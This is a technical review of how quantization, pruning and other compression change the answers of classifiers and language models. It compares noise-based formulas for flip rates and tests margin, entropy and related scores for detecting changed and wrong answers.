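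Shewale and colleagues tested three generative judges with two quantizers each, and the formula's prediction was too low in two of the six cases. Generative judges are general chatbots asked to reply "A" or "B" to say which answer is better, and their margin is the difference between the logits of the two letters. In one case the formula predicted 4.3% and the observed rate was 4.8%. In the other, a 3-billion-parameter judge with INT4-RTN, it predicted 23.6% and the observed rate was 37.6%. The judges flipped some choices that were three to five noise units from the boundary, where the formula gives at most a 0.13% chance of a flip. The formula is therefore not a safe upper limit for other classifiers, despite the 30 over-predictions.

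An operator who only wants to know the flip rate can often measure it directly. With 200 RewardBench pairs as a sample, the formula's estimate of the flip rate on the remaining pairs was off by 2.35 percentage points on average, while the rate observed in the sample was off by only 0.99 points.

When the new data had different margins, the formula predicted the flip rate better than simply reusing the rate from RewardBench. With σ measured on RewardBench, the formula's average error on the mathematics pairs was 0.59 points, whereas the RewardBench flip rate was off by 3.40 points. The formula was more accurate because it uses the margins of the new inputs instead of assuming the same mix of margins as in RewardBench. A logistic curve fitted to the margins transferred about as well, so the benefit comes from using margins and not from the bell curve.

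### Why small models flip more answers

A model's flip rate depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of its margins. In the Qwen3 family with NF4, the noise (σ) fell by only 30% between the smallest and the largest reward model, but the ratio of σ to the standard deviation of the margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10. These figures imply that the largest model's margins were spread about 2.4 times as widely. Most of its extra stability came from having fewer small margins, and the rest from lower noise.

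The share of comparisons in the window therefore correlated more strongly with the damage (0.96) than σ did (0.78). Raw values of σ are also hard to compare between model families, because some families produce larger scores than others. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model has the smallest σ in the table but the second-highest flip rate.

The number of flipped answers also depends on the quantizer. INT4-RTN flipped 1.3 to 1.8 times as many RewardBench choices as NF4 on the same Skywork model. GPTQ usually flipped fewer choices than INT4-RTN, but on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model it flipped 9.2%, compared with 7.0% for INT4-RTN. In the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked, GPTQ's output error was about a third of INT4-RTN's. GPTQ minimises the error in each layer's output without regard to margins, so a more accurate copy can still flip more answers, as with the rotated vectors.

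### Counting the answers near the boundary

Felicio gives a similar explanation without assuming a bell curve. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 language models, made by methods such as rounding, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. It relates the flip rate to the density of margins at zero, ρ, which is the share of answers per unit of logit margin right next to the boundary.

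Suppose compression lowers every margin by a small amount d. The answers with margins between 0 and d flip, and they make up a share ρ × d of the total. In practice compression raises about as many margins as it lowers, and raising a margin cannot cause a flip. This halves the count:

flip rate ≈ ρ × (average absolute change in margin) / 2

For the language model Gemma-3-4B, Felicio estimated the density ρ at 0.097. If compression moved the margins by 0.5 on average, about 2.4% of the tokens would flip. Doubling either the density or the average change would double the flip rate.

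When the noise is small, the Gaussian formula gives the same result as Felicio's. The average absolute value of Gaussian noise is 0.80σ, so Felicio's formula becomes 0.40ρσ, and averaging Φ(−m/σ) over evenly spread margins also gives 0.40ρσ. The exact shape of the noise matters little because Felicio's argument requires only that the changes be small, that they go up as often as down, and that their size not depend on the margin.

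Felicio checked these conditions on tokens with a logit margin below 1. Typically, 50.4% of the changes were downward, and no compression method stood out. The observed flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the text. These predictions were much closer than the Gaussian ones for reward models, possibly because Felicio averaged the changes over low-margin tokens only, whereas Shewale and colleagues measured σ over all comparisons. If low-margin answers receive less noise than confident ones, a σ measured over both will predict too many flips.

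Both formulas include only the runner-up, but with more than two classes, a lower-ranked class can also win. In Felicio's data, the top two tokens changed places in 92% of flips under mild compression and in 87% over a wider range. The runner-up can win only when one gap is about as small as the noise, which has a probability proportional to σ. A third class can win only when two gaps are that small at once, which has a probability proportional to σ², so halving the noise halves flips to the runner-up but cuts flips to a third class to a quarter.

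Lower-ranked classes matter more when many of them are tied, like the ten equal rivals of input B in the earlier comparison of scores. With B's logit margin of 2.30 and σ = 1, any one rival has a 1.1% chance of overtaking the top class. The chance that at least one does could be as high as 11%, so the formula may understate the risk about tenfold.

Because most flips go to the runner-up, compression tends to produce mistakes that the source model was already close to making. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this for language models that call software tools. The quantized models' failures closely matched occasional failures of the original models, and only 0.18% were new.

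Felicio also found that the flip rate is close to the average total variation. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the altered models had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. No theorem guarantees a ratio near one. Felicio attributes it to the shape of the models' own probability distributions, since adding independent random noise to the logits gives nearly the same ratio.

### Comparing margins before and after compression

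The noise model implies that a plot of new margins against old ones should scatter around a straight line with a slope of 1, passing through zero. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, fitted such lines for Laya, a text classifier with 421 million parameters that chooses among named options:

margin after = slope × margin before + offset

They measured the new margin for the option that the source model had chosen, so a negative value means a flip. They fitted each line on a random half of 1,494 synthetic inputs and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half. In the next table, the residual is the standard deviation of the new margins around the line and corresponds to σ. R² is the share of the variation in the new margins that the line explains.

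| Change to Laya | Slope | Offset | Residual | R² | Observed flips | Predicted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 6-bit weights | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 0.72 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 0.39 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
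| 30% of weights set to zero | 0.97 | −0.61 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Top 4 layers removed | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Top 8 layers removed | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.4% | 11.6% |

From 8 to 5 bits, the slope is almost exactly 1 and the offset is close to zero, which matches the noise model. At 4 bits, and especially at 3, the margins also fall on average. With 3-bit weights, an answer with an original margin of 1.3 has about an even chance of flipping. If the scatter were the same but the offset were zero, the chance would be 30%.

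Part of this drop may occur because the margin after rounding is measured against whichever rival option scores highest. With several rivals, noise is more likely to raise at least one rival's score than to lower them all. Khan and Tiwari also stored probabilities to four decimals, which capped the margins at about 9.2, so those near the cap could only fall.

Khan and Tiwari tested a proposal by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama that quantization shrinks margins proportionally, which would give a slope below 1, but the slopes for the Laya model barely changed. Shewale and colleagues, however, found that INT4-RTN shrank each margin by about 41% on the mathematics pairs in the smallest reward model. Adding shrinkage and an offset to their formula improved its fit to new comparisons in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

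The prediction fails when whole layers are removed. With four layers removed, the fitted line predicted 19 times as many flips as occurred. With eight removed, most margins shrank to about a ninth of their size, but few answers changed, because scaling all the logits down together doesn't change their order. Total variation is a poor predictor of flips here for the same reason. Khan and Tiwari found 0.92 flips per unit of total variation when they rounded weights and tested on familiar kinds of input, but only 0.07 when they removed layers.

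The fits do work for pruning individual weights. Setting 30% of the weights to zero gave about the same pattern as rounding them to between 3 and 4 bits, and the predicted flip rate was only one percentage point too low.

### What breaks as the noise grows

Even at a fixed number of bits, the noise varies in size from input to input. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 3-bit and 4-bit methods on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Some inputs evidently have large errors under almost any quantizer, and a single σ does not capture this.

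A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose half the inputs have σ = 0.25 and the other half 0.66, so that the overall standard deviation is still 0.5. The average chance of a flip is then:

| Logit margin | One σ for all inputs | Two groups of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 26% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

Mixing the two groups reduces flips near the boundary and makes flips of confident answers about 20 times as common at a margin of 2. If margins are evenly spread, the total number of flips falls by about 9%. Uneven noise could explain some of the over-prediction for reward models and some of the judges' flips at three to five noise units. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since most of the gaps were much larger than 9%. Shewale and colleagues did find more extreme changes than a bell curve would predict in all 16 combinations for which they list the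 relevant statistic.

Felicio's assumption that margins are evenly spread near zero also becomes less accurate as the noise grows and affects predictions further from the boundary. In every model and text Felicio examined, larger margins were less common, so the number of flips should grow more slowly than the noise. But the number of flips to a third class grows faster than the noise. The two errors largely cancel, which helps explain why the simple proportional rule works over such a wide range.

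To find where flips stop growing in proportion to the noise, Felicio compared them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the noise, so flips should grow with the square root of the divergence. They did so up to about 0.25 nats, which covers models with 5- to 8-bit weights and most 4-bit models. Above 1 nat, there were about 1.2 times as many flips as the square root predicts.

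At 2 bits, 94 to 100% of the tokens changed. The two-class noise formula can't exceed 50%, because even unlimited noise only makes the choice between two classes random. With a whole vocabulary, a scrambled model almost never picks the original token. Laya came close to this state at 4 bits when Khan and Tiwari used one scale per weight matrix instead of one for every 32 weights, and 76% of its decisions changed. When a model is this badly damaged, a small source margin is no longer a useful warning that an answer will change, because confident answers change too. The same happens under some badly failing INT8 recipes.

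## Which score best finds the answers that compression changes

In theory, margin should detect changed answers (flips) better than entropy, because compression changes an answer by closing the gap between its top classes. A fair test has to apply several scores to the same flips, and few researchers have run one. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such comparison. The published version, *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), gives the same results for the scores.

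### Four scores on the same flips

Hu and colleagues trained two networks on each of four datasets:

- MNIST, handwritten digits in ten classes (LeNet-1 and LeNet-5)
- CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes (ResNet-20 and Network in Network, or NiN)
- iWildCam, wildlife-camera photographs in 182 classes (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121)
- IMDb, film reviews in two classes (LSTM and GRU, which read a text word by word)

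They used up to four training methods: standard training; quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding in advance; adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs; and Mixup, which blends pairs of training inputs. That gave 30 combinations of network and training method. They then compressed the networks to 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers with TensorFlow Lite (since renamed LiteRT) and Apple's Core ML.

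For each combination, they collected every input that flipped in at least one build and added an equal number of randomly chosen inputs that never flipped. For each score separately, they fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that turns the score into a probability of a flip. They used nine tenths of the sample for the fit and measured the AUROC on the remaining tenth. The next table shows the results averaged over the four training methods, without the two IMDb networks.

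| Network | Entropy | Gini score | Least confidence | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| NiN | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

On all six networks, the margin detects flips best, followed by least confidence, the Gini score and entropy. One would expect this order if the classes below the top two, which only the margin ignores, carry little information about flips.

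The margin's lead over entropy ranges from 2 points on DenseNet-121 to 17 points on LeNet-5. Entropy also depends more on how the network was trained. On LeNet-1 it ranged from 0.71 with adversarial training to 0.96 with quantization-aware training, while the margin stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. This may be partly because training methods can change the scale of the logits, and entropy is sensitive to that scale.

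### What 27 wins out of 30 are worth

Hu and colleagues report that the margin did best in 27 of the 30 combinations. Six of those 27 use IMDb, where the margin ties with entropy and least confidence at a perfect 1.00. IMDb has two classes, so all four scores rank its inputs identically and its results cannot show which score is better. In the other 24 combinations, the margin won outright in 21 and lost in three, by only 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

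The IMDb rows are still a useful check on the method, and they reveal a problem. With adversarial training, the Gini score has an AUROC of 0.83 on the LSTM and 0.50 on the GRU, while the other three scores have 1.00. The regression alone can't cause this difference, because a rising curve keeps the inputs in the same order.

One possible cause is that each score was tested on its own tiny random sample. With standard training, only 5 of the ordinary IMDb test reviews flipped on the GRU and 13 on the LSTM. A balanced sample for the GRU would contain ten reviews and leave one for the test, but an AUROC needs at least two, one flipped and one not. Even with reviews from other websites added, the test could hold no more than about 16. The 0.83 matches 5/6, the AUROC when a score orders five of six pairs correctly, as could happen with two flips and three other reviews.

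Another possible cause is a cut-off. Both versions describe computing the AUROC from test predictions "with a threshold of 95%". If this means that Hu and colleagues first used the threshold to convert the regression's output to yes or no, the AUROC depends on the fitted curve as well as the ranking. An AUROC of exactly 0.50 would then mean that every test review fell on the same side of the cut-off. The cut-off would affect the other datasets too, so some of the gaps in the table could come from the fitting.

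Neither version states clearly whether the samples include distorted or otherwise shifted data, but the MNIST samples almost certainly do. Compression changed the answers of LeNet-5 with standard training on only six ordinary test images, so a sample of ordinary images alone would contain 12 images, with one or two in the test set. An AUROC from two images can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, yet the published value for the margin is 0.974. Unless Hu and colleagues averaged many random splits, that figure must include distorted images, either through pooling or averaging over test sets. The MNIST rows, where the margin has its largest leads, therefore provide little evidence about clean digits.

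It is also unclear which model's probabilities they scored. The 2022 version describes some flips as cases where the original model was confident, but elsewhere it attributes the small margins to the quantized models. The published version keeps only the second statement. When compression is mild, the two models' margins are nearly the same, so the choice hardly matters. It could matter a great deal for DenseNet-121, whose 8-bit TensorFlow Lite build lost 19 points of accuracy and flipped the predictions for 35% of the ordinary test images.

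Small differences between scores also deserve caution. For ResNet-20 with standard training, the published example contains 536 flips and 500 other images, all from the ordinary test set. With a tenth of those images, about 104, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a single one-point lead is weak evidence that one score is better. The consistent order across six networks is better evidence, although networks trained on the same dataset aren't fully independent.

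### Balanced samples make flagging look easier

Using equal numbers of flips and non-flips does not bias the AUROC, which compares one of each at a time, but it gives a misleading impression of how many flagged inputs will be flips. In the ResNet-20 example, 426 of the 536 flips had a maximum probability below 0.8, against 38 of the 500 other images. If every image below 0.8 were flagged, about 92% of the flagged images in this sample would be flips.

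In the full test set, 9,464 of the 10,000 images did not flip. If 7.6% of those also fall below 0.8, the system would flag about 720 of them along with the 426 flips, so only 37% of the flagged images would be flips. A reviewer would have to look at about 1,150 images to find four fifths of the changed answers.

### A later comparison on a language model

*Precision on Demand* (Khan, Logesh L and Misri, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison of margin and entropy. It tests Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The source model was the 8-bit version, and the compressed model used only the top four bits of each stored 8-bit weight. Khan and colleagues fed both models the text that the 8-bit model had written and compared their next-token choices at 36,724 steps. The choices differed at 3.79% of those steps.

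They computed both scores from the 4-bit model's output. The logit margin had an AUROC of 0.959 and entropy 0.928, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. A gap of three points sounds minor, but it matters more when a system can recheck only a small share of its choices:

| Share of steps flagged | Flips caught by margin | Flips caught by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 33% | 23% |
| 6–7% | 63% | 45% |
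| 15% | 94% | 78% |
| about 30% | 100% | 100% |

At 15%, entropy misses nearly four times as many flips as the margin does. In the smallest group, 47% of the steps flagged by the margin were flips, compared with 33% for entropy. 47% is near the practical maximum, because even an exact tie flips only about half the time.

One example shows how entropy can miss a near-tie. At one step the 8-bit model continued with the word "goat", while the 4-bit model chose a formatting symbol. The 4-bit model's logit margin was 0.38, well below the threshold of 1.25 that flags about 15% of steps. Its entropy was 0.69 nats, too low to be flagged at the corresponding threshold of 0.76. An exact tie between two tokens that share all the probability has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Entropy at this threshold can therefore never flag such a tie, however likely the prediction is to flip.

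Khan and colleagues found that entropy did better than the margin at a different task, finding the tenth of steps where the whole probability distribution had changed most, as measured by KL divergence. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.924 and the margin 0.908. This target differs enough from flips that flagging the 15% of steps with the highest exact KL divergence would catch 84% of the flips, fewer than the margin catches from the 4-bit output alone.

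This evidence comes from one small model on one benchmark, with simulated quantization and a simple rounding method. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) measures the margin, but not entropy, in language models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, the source model's margin detected flips with an AUROC of 0.987 on the model LLaDA and 0.939 on the model Dream, each over about 100,000 token choices. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped on LLaDA and 51% on Dream. These results support using the margin, but they can't show that it beats entropy.

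No study has directly compared the two margins either. Hu and colleagues used the probability margin, and Khan and colleagues used the logit margin. The two can rank answers differently when there are many classes. The retriever photograph has a logit margin of 0.15 and a probability margin of 0.02. A two-class answer with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 has nearly the same logit margin, 0.16, but a probability margin of 0.08. If compression adds equal noise to the logit gaps, the two answers are about equally likely to flip, yet the photograph looks much less reliable when judged by probability margin. In theory, this favours the logit margin.

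### Confident flips

Some answers flip despite a large margin. Hu and colleagues counted 3 flips with a probability margin above 0.95 on MNIST, 226 on CIFAR-10, none on IMDb and 9 on iWildCam. All of them came from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit builds, and none from Core ML's.

A probability margin of 0.95 means a logit margin of at least 3.7, since the top class is then at least 39 times as likely as the runner-up. That is more than seven times the noise scale of 0.5. Under the noise formula of Shewale and colleagues, there is practically no chance of even one flip at this margin in a dataset of this size, so either some inputs received far more noise than usual or something else went wrong in the conversion.

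The flip counts also suggest that the conversion was responsible. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit build of NiN flipped 514 answers and Core ML's flipped 45. For ResNet-20, the counts were 456 and 181. Hu and colleagues suggest that the 8-bit conversion moved the decision boundary far in some areas, but they did not trace the cause. An operator who rechecks only small-margin answers would miss all of these flips.

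### Five models and four converters

Rane's converter study, the source of the retriever example, shows more clearly when the margin stops working. Rane took five publicly available models: ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0 (the last two designed for small devices), the small vision transformer DeiT, and DistilBERT, which sorts sentences by sentiment. Rane converted them to 32-bit and INT8 versions with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, following each converter's documented recipe. Rane then compared every answer with the original PyTorch model's on 1,938 sentences and 7,854 images from 20 ImageNet classes.

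Flips caused by the measuring software would invalidate the test, so Rane checked for them first. Rerunning the original models, changing the batch size and using a newer version of PyTorch changed no answers, and neither did any of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions. But TensorRT's default setting, which permits less precise arithmetic, changed up to nine answers per model, so even a nominally 32-bit conversion can cause flips.

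Rane wrote down three claims before the main experiments:

- At least half of the INT8 image recipes that keep accuracy within one percentage point still flip more than 1% of answers.
- For every main INT8 image recipe, the source model's margin predicts flips with an AUROC of at least 0.85, and any two recipes for the same model share flips at least three times as often as chance would predict.
- A set of 200 small-margin inputs, chosen before conversion, detects the builds that flip answers.

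The first claim held for all four recipes that met the accuracy condition, which flipped 2.4 to 4.1% of answers. The second claim failed, as the next table shows.

| Model | INT8 recipes | Flip rate | Accuracy change, points | AUROC of source margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 3 | 0.3–1.8% | +0.05 to −0.93 | 0.98 or higher |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 2.4–8.1% | −0.15 to −1.86 | 0.90–0.97 |
| DeiT | 2 | 3.7–9.7% | −0.06 to −0.80 | 0.92–0.96 |
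| MobileNetV3 | 4 | 10–73% | −2.6 to −55 | 0.68–0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4 | 17–98% | −9.3 to −84 | 0.63–0.84 |

Rane concludes that the margin finds the answers a compression recipe flips if the recipe keeps accuracy, but not if the recipe is broken. That condition is a little too strict. TensorRT's version of ResNet-50 lost 1.9 points of accuracy and ONNX Runtime's version of DeiT narrowly failed the accuracy test, yet the margin's AUROC was at least 0.90 for both. The share of answers flipped seems to be the better guide, since every recipe that flipped less than 10% passed the 0.85 AUROC threshold.

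The part of the claim about shared flips could not hold for the worst recipes. Two recipes cannot share flips three times as often as expected by chance if either one flips more than a third of the inputs. TensorRT's EfficientNet flipped 98% of the images, so it would share 98% of any other recipe's flips by chance alone, and sharing all of them would be only 1.02 times as many. Where recipes stayed accurate, the overlap was large. ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which use similar low-level code, shared ResNet-50 flips 32 times as often as expected by chance.

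### Why the AUROC falls as flips become more common

The drop in AUROC does not require a separate explanation for broken recipes. The noise model predicts a gradual decline as the flip rate rises. Suppose margins are evenly spread from 0 to some large value M, and compression adds Gaussian noise with a scale σ much smaller than M. Write f for the flip rate:

- The flip rate is f = 0.40σ/M.
- The average margin of a flipped input is 0.63σ, which equals 1.57f × M.
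- A flipped input therefore has a smaller margin than a random input with probability 1 − 1.57f.

Some of those random inputs, a share f, are flips themselves, and a comparison between two flips is a coin toss. Leaving them out gives

AUROC = (1 − 1.57f − 0.5f) / (1 − f) = 1 − 1.07f / (1 − f)

For small flip rates, the AUROC is roughly one minus the flip rate. Khan and Tiwari measured how well the source margin ranks flips for the text classifier Laya, which allows a comparison with the formula:

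| Change to Laya | Flip rate | AUROC from the formula | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6-bit weights | 1.5% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5-bit weights | 2.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4-bit weights | 5.4% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 3-bit weights | 15.3% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 30% of weights set to zero | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10% of feed-forward units removed | 18.3% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Top 8 layers removed | 2.4% | 0.97 | 0.91 |

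The formula matches the measurements more closely than its assumptions justify, since it assumes evenly spread margins and Laya's are not. It is least accurate for layer removal, where the noise model also failed to predict the number of flips. For Rane's four versions of ResNet-50, the formula gives 0.91 to 0.97, and the measured range was 0.90 to 0.97. For Qwen3-0.6B, it gives 0.958, and Khan and colleagues measured 0.959, though they used the compressed model's margins.

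According to the formula, the AUROC drops below 0.85 once about 12% of answers flip. All four EfficientNet recipes and at least two of the four MobileNetV3 recipes flipped more than that, so they would probably have missed the 0.85 threshold even if their errors had been ordinary noise.

If the noise is independent of the input, the formula also gives the highest AUROC that any score computed from the source model's output can reach, because only the margin affects the chance of a flip. When the margin's AUROC is near this limit, entropy or any other such score can add little. A better detector would need information about which inputs receive unusually large noise, which the source model's probabilities might not contain.

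AUROCs from different recipes are hard to compare because this ceiling drops as the flip rate rises. A fall from 0.99 at 8 bits to 0.78 at 3 bits does not mean the margin has become a worse choice of score.

When compression badly damages a model, changing how the model is compressed is more useful than looking for a better score. Khan and Tiwari found that PyTorch's dynamic INT8 conversion changed 30% of Laya's answers. Keeping only the output projections of the feed-forward blocks in full precision reduced this to 2.9%. Rane tried keeping one type of operation at a time in full precision in ONNX Runtime's image models, but this never fixed more than 61% of the changed answers.

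### The same recipe can flip different images

The same INT8 recipe can flip different inputs from one build to the next. Rane built each INT8 image model twice, using a separate set of 256 inputs each time to set the quantization ranges. With ONNX Runtime, the first ResNet-50 build differed from the source model on 4.07% of the images, and the two builds differed from each other on 3.44%. For DeiT with LiteRT, the figures were 3.65% and 4.16%. A published flip rate therefore describes a particular build as well as the converter.

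The two builds share some of their errors. If their noise were independent, the difference between them would have about 1.4 times as much noise as either build. When noise is small, the number of changed predictions grows in proportion to it, so the builds should disagree with each other about 1.4 times as often as each disagrees with the source. The actual ratios were lower, at about 0.85 for ResNet-50 and 1.14 for DeiT.

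Even so, many individual flips depend on which data were used to set the ranges. In a sample of flipped images, switching to the other range-setting data restored the original answer for 41% of ResNet-50's flips and 46% of DeiT's. It restored only 10% on EfficientNet, where ONNX Runtime's recipe had lowered accuracy by 60 points and most flips came from a persistent fault in the conversion.

Retraining had a similar effect, mostly replacing old flips with new ones. Hu and colleagues added the flipped inputs to the training data, trained for a few more rounds and compressed the networks again. On NiN, the number of flips fell from 540 to 401, but 354 of the 401 were new. On the iWildCam ResNet-50, it fell from 469 to 462, and 438 of those were new.

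This limits how accurately any score can predict which inputs will flip in a particular build. The source model's margin is the same for every build, so it identifies the inputs at risk, but the details of the conversion determine which of them flip. An operator who kept a list of known flips instead would have to remake it after every rebuild.

### Two hundred close calls as a test of a build

Rane's third claim uses this stability. From a pool of 2,000 training inputs, Rane selected the 200 with the smallest source margins before converting anything. Rane's rule was to flag a build if the model's answer changed on any of these probe inputs. The probes require no labels and take far less time than a full evaluation.

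The rule flagged all 40 image builds that flipped predictions on at least 0.5% of the evaluation images, and all six text builds that met the same threshold. It flagged none of the 35 conversions that flipped no predictions. Ranking the image builds by the share of probes that flipped also gave almost the same order as the full evaluation (rank correlation 0.988).

For comparison, 200 randomly chosen inputs caught 38 of the 40 image builds and four of the six text builds. Random inputs do so well because a flip rate of 2.4% gives a 99% chance of at least one flip among 200. They are less reliable for mild damage, since the chance is only 63% at a flip rate of 0.5%. With so few builds, the difference in detection could be luck, as Rane acknowledges. The number of flips is better evidence. LiteRT's INT8 version of ResNet-50 gave changed answers on 51 of the small-margin probes and 10 of the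 random ones.

An engineer can use the probe set to detect that a conversion has changed the model's behaviour, but not to find out which customer's photograph will get a new label or whether that label is wrong. The rule is also very strict, since one flip among 200 borderline probes may correspond to a tiny flip rate in normal use. An engineer who accepts a few flips would need to set a higher limit by comparing probe results with full evaluations of several builds.

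Rane ran the phone-oriented converters on desktop processors, whose rounding may differ from that of phone chips, and used only 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both choices could change the flip rates. Rane also selected the probes by margin alone, so we don't know whether 200 high-entropy inputs would have worked as well. The Qwen3 results suggest they would catch fewer flips, because a high-entropy set can leave out the two-way ties that compression changes most easily.

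## Whether the scores find wrong answers as well as changed ones

The margin is better than the other scores at finding flips, but not at finding errors. In theory, maximum probability should rank errors best, because it is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. In recent tests, maximum probability, the margin and entropy mostly came within 0.02 AUROC of one another. All three miss wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

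### The best ranking when the probabilities are accurate

Suppose every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing an input to a person has a loss of c. If the class probabilities are accurate, the predicted class is wrong with probability 1 − p₁, which is also the expected loss from answering. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p₁ is less than c and pass the input on when it is more. This is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper that Cattelan and Silva cite for the proof.

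If a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the system should answer whenever p₁ exceeds 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the probabilities can be imprecise as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

The same ranking is best when a reviewer can check only a fixed number of inputs. The expected number of errors among the accepted answers is the sum of their values of 1 − p₁. Replacing an accepted input with a rejected one that has a higher p₁ reduces this sum, so accepting the inputs with the highest p₁ gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage. This ranking also has the highest AUROC. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that no score computed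 from the same information can beat the true chance of being right.

The rule holds only if all mistakes are equally serious. Suppose a skin classifier labels two spots harmless, each with probability 0.95. It gives the remaining 0.05 to melanoma for the first spot and to another harmless condition for the second. Maximum probability gives both spots the same score, but a doctor should look at the first.

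Detecting flips requires ranking the inputs differently. In the next example, input C has one strong rival to the top class and input D has eleven weak ones. The last row uses the noise formula with σ = 0.5.

| | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 | 0.45, then 0.05 for each of 11 classes |
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 40% | 55% |
| Logit margin | 0.46 | 2.20 |
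| Chance of a flip | 18% | under 0.01% |

The prediction for input D is more likely to be wrong, but the prediction for input C is far more likely to change under compression, so no single ranking of the two inputs can be right for finding both wrong answers and changed ones.

### What changes when the probabilities are inaccurate

A model's probabilities can be inaccurate and still rank its answers correctly. If a model is right 80% of the time when its maximum probability is 0.9, and 70% of the time when it is 0.8, it is overconfident, but the answers with higher probabilities are still right more often. Only the threshold has to change, and recalibration can do that.

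The ranking suffers when the error in the stated probabilities differs between inputs. If a stated 0.9 means 90% accuracy for animals but only 60% for vehicles, maximum probability gives a safe answer and a risky one the same score. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues had earlier found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which would help in the example above.

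Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A model that is right on 90% of inputs and gives every answer a probability of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration only requires the probabilities to match accuracy across groups of answers, while the optimal rule needs an accurate probability for each input.

Poor ranking kept the error rate high on EfficientNet-V2-XL, the ImageNet classifier on which entropy did so badly before tuning. With maximum probability as the score, the error rate on the images it classified never fell below 5%, however few it classified. At low coverage, rejecting more images even raised the error rate on the rest. After Cattelan and Silva tuned the confidence score, without retraining the network, it could classify 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

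One way to check for such problems is to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) does this with the internal features of image classifiers, and measures the remaining ranking error by how much the second model outperforms least confidence. This difference is better read as a minimum, since a stronger model might find errors that this one missed.

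### How the scores compare at finding errors

Engineers used output scores to reject doubtful inputs long before modern networks. The earliest practical example Cattelan and Silva found, from 1990, used the logit margin. Maximum probability became the standard baseline after *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on images, text and speech. The next table gives some of the paper's results.

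| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC | Average maximum probability of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| IMDb | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the probabilities literally because of the results in the last column. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average probability of 0.86, yet the AUROC was 0.97 because right answers scored higher still. Even with that AUROC, only 48% of the flagged images were errors, averaged over thresholds, because there were so few errors on MNIST.

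They also tried the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, and it gave much the same results as maximum probability. This divergence equals log K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. Their results therefore already showed that entropy and maximum probability perform almost equally well.

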